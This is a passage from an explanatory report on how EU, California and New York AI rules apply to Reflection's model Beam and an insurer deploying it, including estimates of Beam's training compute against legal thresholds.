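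The insurer still has duties for its system. If it builds one for its own use under its own name, it can count as the system's provider as well as its user. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as pricing life and health insurance or deciding who gets credit. These rules require risk management, logs and human oversight, but had not yet taken effect in December 2026. Sorting claims for staff to review is probably not high-risk. Ordinary insurance and privacy law applies either way, so the insurer can't blame Reflection if the system mishandles a medical file.

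### Is Beam large enough for the strictest rules?

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so Beam's initial training took about 6 × 23 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold. The two shorter stages that followed added about 4%.

The computation used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because Reflection hasn't published the number of tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six more. If the 100 million attempts averaged 100,000 tokens each, they would have added about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, bringing the total to roughly 5.3 × 10²⁴. Reaching the EU threshold would take an average of about 360,000 tokens, which seems unlikely because a typical attempt lasted 12 minutes. Beam is therefore probably below the threshold, but only Reflection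 can be certain, since this estimate leaves out the judge models, the safety model and the extra computation that attention requires on long texts.

| Law | Threshold in operations | Beam's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model (Commission guideline) | 10²³ | Above |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Probably below |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Below |

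How state law applies is clearer. Even if all 10,500 chips had run at full 16-bit speed for the four weeks of reinforcement learning, they would have performed about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Adding the earlier training still leaves Beam well short of the 10²⁶ threshold. The main duties in both states also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, far more than FutureSearch forecasts for Reflection.

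Reflection has written its own safety framework anyway. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025, before Reflection had released a model. Beam's larger successor could cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and Reflection would then have to meet the rules for such models even if it gave the weights away.
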